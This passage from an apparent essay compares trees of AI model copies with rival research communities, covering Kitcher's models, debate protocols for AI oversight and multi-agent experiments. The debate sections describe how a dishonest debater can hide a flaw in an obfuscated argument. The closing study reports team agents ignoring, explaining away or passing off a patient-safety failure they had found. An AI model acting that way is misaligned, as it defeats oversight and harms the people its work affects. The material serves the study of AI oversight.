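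Eight copies in eight basins are diverse, although nobody planned it. Sharing would probably reduce that diversity, much as full communication among Zollman's doctors could lead them to stop testing a good treatment too early. But isolation can also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their sycophancy runs, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, though they had only one run of each kind.

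A director can try to get both benefits by controlling when agents share results. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that directs others. The director should give them the task without revealing its favorite hypothesis, let them share results only after they have recorded their independent findings, and send agents that converge toward neglected ideas. It should also keep a register of approaches and reopen a blocked one when a new test becomes available. This is a sensible way to run a tree of copies, but all the variety still depends on explicit instructions.

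### Near-duplicate ideas, from 2024 to 2026

The worry that copies of one model will repeat each other's ideas predates these teams of agents. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. All but about 200 per topic were near-duplicates of earlier ones, and new batches contained fewer and fewer fresh ideas. That model is now long out of date, so the figure doesn't describe current systems.

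*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found a much smaller difference between AI systems and people, although it used a different method. It compared AI-generated ideas with equal numbers of human papers in the same research areas and measured how far apart the items in each collection were. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out.

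Mixing models helped only a little. Ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. Asaria and colleagues warn that agents start out alike even when they come from different model families. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study that found model-generated ideas clustering in narrow regions, and suggests that adding more agents may not solve this.

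Even when copies herd strongly, one may still choose a neglected approach. If each copy independently has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent in a team of five and 87 percent in a team of 100. Copies cost little to run, so a large tree may cover unlikely approaches. Adding copies doesn't help with an approach the model would never propose, and an approach that only one copy chooses can still be rejected in favor of the one most copies prefer.

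### Reputation or shared memory

Few experiments give AI agents anything like a scientific reputation. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, October 2025) describes one that does, using a system called ASCollab that borrows the idea of an epistemic landscape from Weisberg and Muldoon. Sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, searched cancer data for new findings over 40 rounds. Each agent's instructions assigned it an area of expertise and a style of research, such as a preference for exploring or for working alone.

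In every round, each agent wrote a report. Two other agents with relevant expertise reviewed it without knowing who wrote it, and a third compared it with related reports. The better half of the reports went into a searchable archive. A public register listed each agent's expertise, accepted papers and citations, and agents could use it to find collaborators.

Liu and colleagues also ran agents with the same computing budget but without the archive or the register, and compared the top 25 findings from each group. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings were near-duplicates, which the researchers had to filter out to get 25 different ones. ASCollab's top 25 had no duplicates. A specialist rated ASCollab's findings as more novel and better supported, and they involved a wider range of genes.

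The agents with reputations spread out, which seems to support Kitcher, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. The isolated agents lacked both the register, which gave the others reputations, and the archive, which let them see what had already been found. An agent that can search the archive can avoid repeating a finding even if it doesn't care about citations, and 16 isolated human laboratories would repeat one another's work too. To separate the explanations, Liu and colleagues would have needed teams with only the archive and teams with only the register. If the isolated agents kept their assigned research styles, as the description of the comparison implies, the result does show that assigning different styles isn't enough.

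### What a prize would do to copies

Researchers have made copies of a model compete, but they have barely tested how competition affects the copies' choice of approach. Zhou and colleagues mention RSI Arena, in which ten agents compete to improve the same model. The closest thing to Kitcher's country of egoists is a simulated research community in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models. Ten copies of the Chinese model Kimi K3 choose from about 1,500 open problems. The first accepted paper on a problem closes it, and any other copy working on it has been scooped. Collecting credit for papers is one way to win. In another version, the copies share one goal and divide the work.

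Comparing the two versions could show whether the race spreads copies out, but *K2-Horizon* doesn't report a comparison because the simulation was meant to produce training data. The comparison would also be an imperfect test, because the agents start with different personalities and disciplines, and with 1,500 problems available they can avoid one another by picking different problems instead of trying rival approaches to the same one.

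Kitcher's model suggests that a prize could even backfire among copies. His chemists switch methods one at a time, but suppose that 20 copies must choose at the same moment, each expecting the others to use X-rays. Each works out that building models would nearly double its chance of the prize, so all 20 build models, and the chance of finding the structure is only 29.5 percent.

The copies can escape this by choosing at random, or by choosing in turn with a public register of who is doing what. With the same ceilings and the same $k$ as before, the outcomes are:

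| How the 20 copies choose | On X-rays | Building models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, each expecting the others to use X-rays | 0 | 20 | 29.5% |
| At random, each wanting the prize | about 15 | about 5 | 74.4% |
| In turn with a register, each wanting the prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| At random, all wanting only the answer | about 12 | about 8 | 77.3% |
| In turn with a register, all wanting only the answer | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

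In the second row, each copy chooses X-rays with a probability of 77 percent, at which both methods offer the same chance of the prize. In this example, copies who share a goal always do better than copies who want the prize, as long as both use the same way of choosing. In the model, the copies know about both methods, but a prize might still help if it made them search harder for an approach that none of them would otherwise propose. To test this, researchers could give identical teams the same register and archive, promise credit for the first success to only half of the teams, and compare the entropy of the two groups' methods.

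## How a wrong division of the problem gets caught

Spreading researchers over several approaches helps only if someone can later tell which approaches were wrong. Kitcher's example of the very important molecule avoids this difficulty because everyone in it can recognize the right structure. Theories are harder to judge. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could always hope that more work would resolve the remaining difficulties, and so could the copies in a tree whose subquestions were built around phlogiston.

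### A fair trial for the weaker theory

Kitcher treats this case in a second model. A field has two incompatible theories, exactly one of which is true, and everyone agrees that the first is true with probability $q_1$ and the second with probability $q_2$. Both have unsolved problems, as phlogiston theory did with the weight that metals gain when heated. The community reaches what Kitcher calls a conclusive state when its scientists have solved one theory's problems but not the other's, even though enough people worked on the other to give it a real chance. If nobody works on the second theory, its problems remain unsolved even if it is true, so the fact that they are unsolved can't settle which theory is true.

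Kitcher compares two plans. If everyone works on the likelier theory and it is true, the community gains $u_1$, the best possible outcome. If it is false, the community loses the same amount, because all the work was wasted. If the scientists split up, they gain a smaller amount, $u_2$, when they reach a conclusive state, and nothing when they don't. Let $p$ be the chance that scientists clear up the problems of a true theory when enough of them work on it. If there are enough scientists for both theories, splitting up is better when

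$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

Suppose the first theory has a 55 percent chance of being true and the second 45 percent, with $p = 0.6$, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0.5$. Splitting up is then worth 0.30 and concentrating 0.10. If the first theory has a 90 percent chance, splitting up is still worth 0.30, but concentrating is worth 0.80. The two options are worth the same when the first theory has a 65 percent chance.

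Credit can produce the split here too. If 20 scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, they divide 11 to 9 in the first example, provided nine people are enough for a fair trial. At 90 to 10, a theory that needs six people would attract nobody, which is the right result in this model.

Kitcher's model gives concentration an advantage by assuming that a united community working on the true theory always gets the full benefit, while a divided one succeeds only 60 percent of the time. If both succeeded only 60 percent of the time, splitting up would be better unless the favored theory had more than about an 81 percent chance of being true.

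Another assumption that favors splitting up is that scientists can never clear up all the problems of a false theory, so a conclusive state always favors the true one. Kitcher himself calls this "very optimistic". He admits in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible, though his preliminary work on a more complicated version suggested that the simple one is often close enough. In the example, this holds up to a point. Suppose that scientists have some chance of clearing up a false theory's problems, and that the community loses 1 if it adopts a false theory. At 55 to 45, splitting up remains better as long as that chance is below about 29 percent. Above that, splitting up leads the community to a false theory too often to be worthwhile.

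### What a parent can check

In a tree of delegated questions, the copy that asks a question (the parent) can test the answers it gets, for instance by asking again in different words. Nobody tests the parent's choice of questions in the same way. The copy one level higher sees the parent's answer but not the questions the parent failed to ask, and the person at the top has no one above them to check their choice of questions.

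This limits what checking can achieve. In the earlier example, each of the job's ten subtasks has a 90 percent chance of coming out right. If the parent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the job's chance of success rises from 35 to 90 percent. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that the parent chose the wrong subtasks, the job's chance of success is 72 percent, and perfect checking would raise it only to 80.

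Checking the answers helps indirectly by making a failure easier to interpret. When an unchecked job in this example fails, the chance that the division was at fault is about 28 percent, because a slip by one of the ten copies is a more likely explanation. When a carefully checked job fails, the chance is about 72 percent, so the parent has good reason to start again with different questions. This works only if the failure is visible, which it isn't when the tree returns a plausible but wrong theory.

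Rivals can expose a poor division without knowing how the other side divided the question, as Lavoisier did to the phlogiston chemists. The two arrangements therefore differ most on questions that nobody in the tree has asked:

| Mistake | Tree of copies | Community of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is wrong | The parent can ask again or test it | A rival can rebuild the result, as one lab in Research City did |
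| The division leaves out the approach that works | The parent has to think of it | Another group may succeed with it |
| A false theory seems to solve all its problems | The parent will probably accept it | Rivals may accept it too, unless their own theory does as well |
| Everybody shares a false assumption | Nobody in the tree notices | Nobody in the community notices |

A tree can reach a conclusive state too, if the parent thinks to give each theory to enough copies.

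### Rivalry inside the tree

Debate, an AI safety method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a rival to the directed process. Two AI systems argue over an answer while a person judges, and the verdict determines their reward in training. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a debater, unlike a copy in an ordinary amplification tree, is rewarded for exposing a mistake.

Beth Barnes, who tested forms of debate with human players while at OpenAI, explained how debate relates to HCH to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. One debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other moves down it in search of a flawed claim at the bottom. If a capable opponent reaches the bottom and finds no flaw, the judge can trust the whole tree after seeing a single path. In her example, two AI systems each propose a holiday destination. One points out that the traveler's passport won't be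 ready in time, and the other replies that expediting the passport costs less than flying to the rival destination. In this version of debate, the two sides defend rival answers as well as criticize each other.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example involving a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step that relies on an outside library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs.

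Debate seems to help with the parent's problem because it gives somebody a reason to attack the way an argument divides the question, but a dishonest debater can use the division to hide a mistake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw with the computing power available. Suppose a debater offers a 20-step proof that a perpetual motion machine works. The opponent knows the conclusion is false, but the steps are so difficult that the opponent can only guess which one is wrong, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If the opponent attacks a sound step, the judge may conclude that the proof holds. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in experiments.

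One early remedy required debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up most of the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and argue that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. He can therefore give low probabilities to the steps of the perpetual motion proof without knowing which one is wrong, and Alice can't show that any estimate is unreasonable.

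This protection can also lead to the rejection of correct proofs. If all 20 steps of a different proof are correct, Bob can rate each at 95 percent. Each rating is only slightly wrong, but if the steps are independent, together they give the proof only a 36 percent chance of being right. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her division is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the whole. True claims that have only unstable proofs lose. Bob can still defeat false claims on average, using about as much computing as Alice.

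The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's six authors later found the error and corrected the definition to use each subclaim's probability on its own.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen later proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either object that Alice's division is too sensitive to small errors or contest one subclaim. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and Bob might have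 to check all 50 to find it. In that case he objects to the division, and Alice loses.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written $\rho$. Bob can always choose subclaims so that a false claim gives him at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim. In the example with two-thirds support, $\rho$ is 4. If the debate continues for $d$ levels, his chance of ending on a false claim that a person can judge is at least

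$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^d$$

With three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 300 debates are enough to expose one 99 percent of the time. The full tree would have nearly a million claims at the bottom. By contrast, a proof whose 99 steps must all be right has a $\rho$ of 99. A division is much easier to check when several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion than when every part is essential, for roughly the same reason that rival approaches are safer than subtasks.

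The new protocol also makes honest play each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 version Bob's winning response could depend in a complicated way on Alice's strategy. The guarantee now holds for every individual question instead of on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only as a black box that answers questions.

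These protocols partly answer the question of who checks the parent. Everyone has to agree beforehand on a simple rule for combining the subclaims, and a person must be able to see that right answers to the subclaims would settle the claim. A person who notices that a division leaves out something essential can reject it, but Ought's judges found missing evidence much harder to spot than a bad step. A judge in 1780 might have agreed that the phlogiston theory would be true if it explained most known cases of burning. A critic who only exposed the theory's weaknesses would have left the judge without a theory, whereas Lavoisier offered another one.

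Barnes also pointed out that a model may rely on a rule of thumb just because it worked across its training data, and the other side in a debate can't check this without going through all the data. An experienced chemist's sense that a method is promising may be just as hard to divide into claims that others can check.

### Slips under central checking

The evidence for hierarchy is better when the mistakes are slips in carrying out the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all given the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the centralized teams, one agent divided the task and checked the others' results. In the independent teams, the agents worked alone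 and a final step joined their answers.

Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures, based on the agents' working records, estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, with a single agent counting as 1. They don't measure how often teams failed. Independent teams solved 37.0 percent of tasks and a single agent solved 46.6 percent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralized teams solved 46.3 percent, so checking mostly made up for the losses from working as a team. Error amplification didn't significantly predict performance by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

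The independent agents were not rivals in Kitcher's sense, because nobody compared their answers or chose the best one. The experiment therefore fairly tests central checking against no checking, but not hierarchy against competition.

How well a team did depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. On financial analysis tasks, a single agent scored 34.9 percent and centralized teams 63.1, a relative improvement of 80.8 percent. One agent could study the news, another the company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the central agent combined their findings. On PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8 percent, centralized teams 28.2 and independent teams 17.0, which is 70 percent below the single agent.

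In the PlanCraft records, a single agent built a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. The centralized team divided the same task wrongly, assigning one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, because the recipe took an instant to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The central agent checked its assistants' work but not whether the task needed assistants. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may divide such tasks more sensibly.

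A mistake by the central agent is also especially dangerous because all the other agents rely on its messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Spark to Fire* that small errors can become a false consensus as agents reuse them, and that teams are particularly vulnerable to errors in the agents that most messages pass through.

### Redrawing the teams midway

Agents can also repair a division after they start work. *AutoScientists* describes a system without a central planner in which nine agents divide themselves into teams. Three analysts propose experiments, and the other six agents run them. All nine can read every result, including failures. When recent experiments have produced no improvement, an analyst reopens the discussion. The agents then propose directions, criticize one another's proposals and vote on when to stop, and one of them writes a new list of teams. They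 can create, merge, split or close teams.

Other rules push the agents to question their own plans. At least one of every two new proposals must be bold, for example an experiment that could refute the team's current hypothesis. An analyst who can't think of one has to publicly explain why. The agents also keep a register of dead ends, and anyone who wants to reopen one must say what would be different this time.

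The most useful tests removed parts of this system. The agents' task was to improve a program that trains a small language model, with a score for which lower is better and a starting value of 0.998. Three variants kept the parallel agents, the shared results and the mutual criticism but didn't allow the teams to change:

| How the teams worked | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The researchers set the teams beforehand, and they stayed fixed | 0.9833 |
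| The agents formed their own teams, which then stayed fixed | 0.9806 |
| The agents started with the full system's own teams, which then stayed fixed | 0.9794 |
| The agents could reorganize (three runs) | 0.9777, 0.9780, 0.9795 |

The paper compares each variant with the full system's score of 0.9777 (lower is better). Fixed teams with the same starting division scored 0.9794, which the paper takes as a sign that reorganizing helps even teams that start well. The repeated runs make this doubtful, because one run of the full system ended at 0.9795 and each variant was run only once. The full system's advantage is clearer over the teams that the researchers set beforehand, which did worse than every run of the full system by a margin several times the normal variation.

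The records of that variant show that two of the analysts received results that should have led them to abandon their teams' hypotheses, but they couldn't because the teams were fixed. The researchers extended the run from 47 to 71 experiments, and it made no further progress. The agents had discovered that the division was wrong but lacked the authority to replace it. A copy in a tree that can report only on its own subquestion may be in the same position.

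Being able to redraw the teams is one of several safeguards. On three biomedical tasks, keeping the teams fixed also lowered scores, but removing another part of the system lowered them more: the analysts on one task, criticism between agents on another, and the shared record on the third.

In all these tasks, the agents had a score for how well they were doing, and a lack of improvement triggered the discussion. A team that keeps making small gains with a poor approach wouldn't trigger it, nor would a team working on a question that has no score, as anyone developing a theory of burning was in 1780.

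### When nobody checks the whole

Even a visible failure helps only if someone checks for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the task among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

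More capable models were not always better at teamwork. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

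Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' working records and found that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases than the team. When the researchers adjusted for whether anybody had tested the program, found the problem and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points. On the recommender task, these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

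The remedies that fit most naturally into a tree failed. Having agents review each programmer's piece before accepting it didn't reliably help, even when the instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. It helped most to make one programmer responsible for the whole program, with permission to change anybody's code, and to have the manager first write down the safety requirements for everyone. With both measures, the teams usually came close to the single agent, although the Opus 4.6 team still trailed by 8 points on the recommender.

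All the models came from one company, and a program that catches fewer patients at lower cost reflects a bad choice between two goals more than a wrong theory. But the study shows copies of one model neglecting a problem that each would probably have handled if it had worked alone, although none had a career to protect or a rival to beat. A tree could likewise give one agent the job of testing the parent's division and the power to change it. The agent in charge of safety in the sepsis task knew what to look for because the instructions stated a target of 95 percent, but an agent assigned to question the phlogiston chemist's subquestions would have had no such target.
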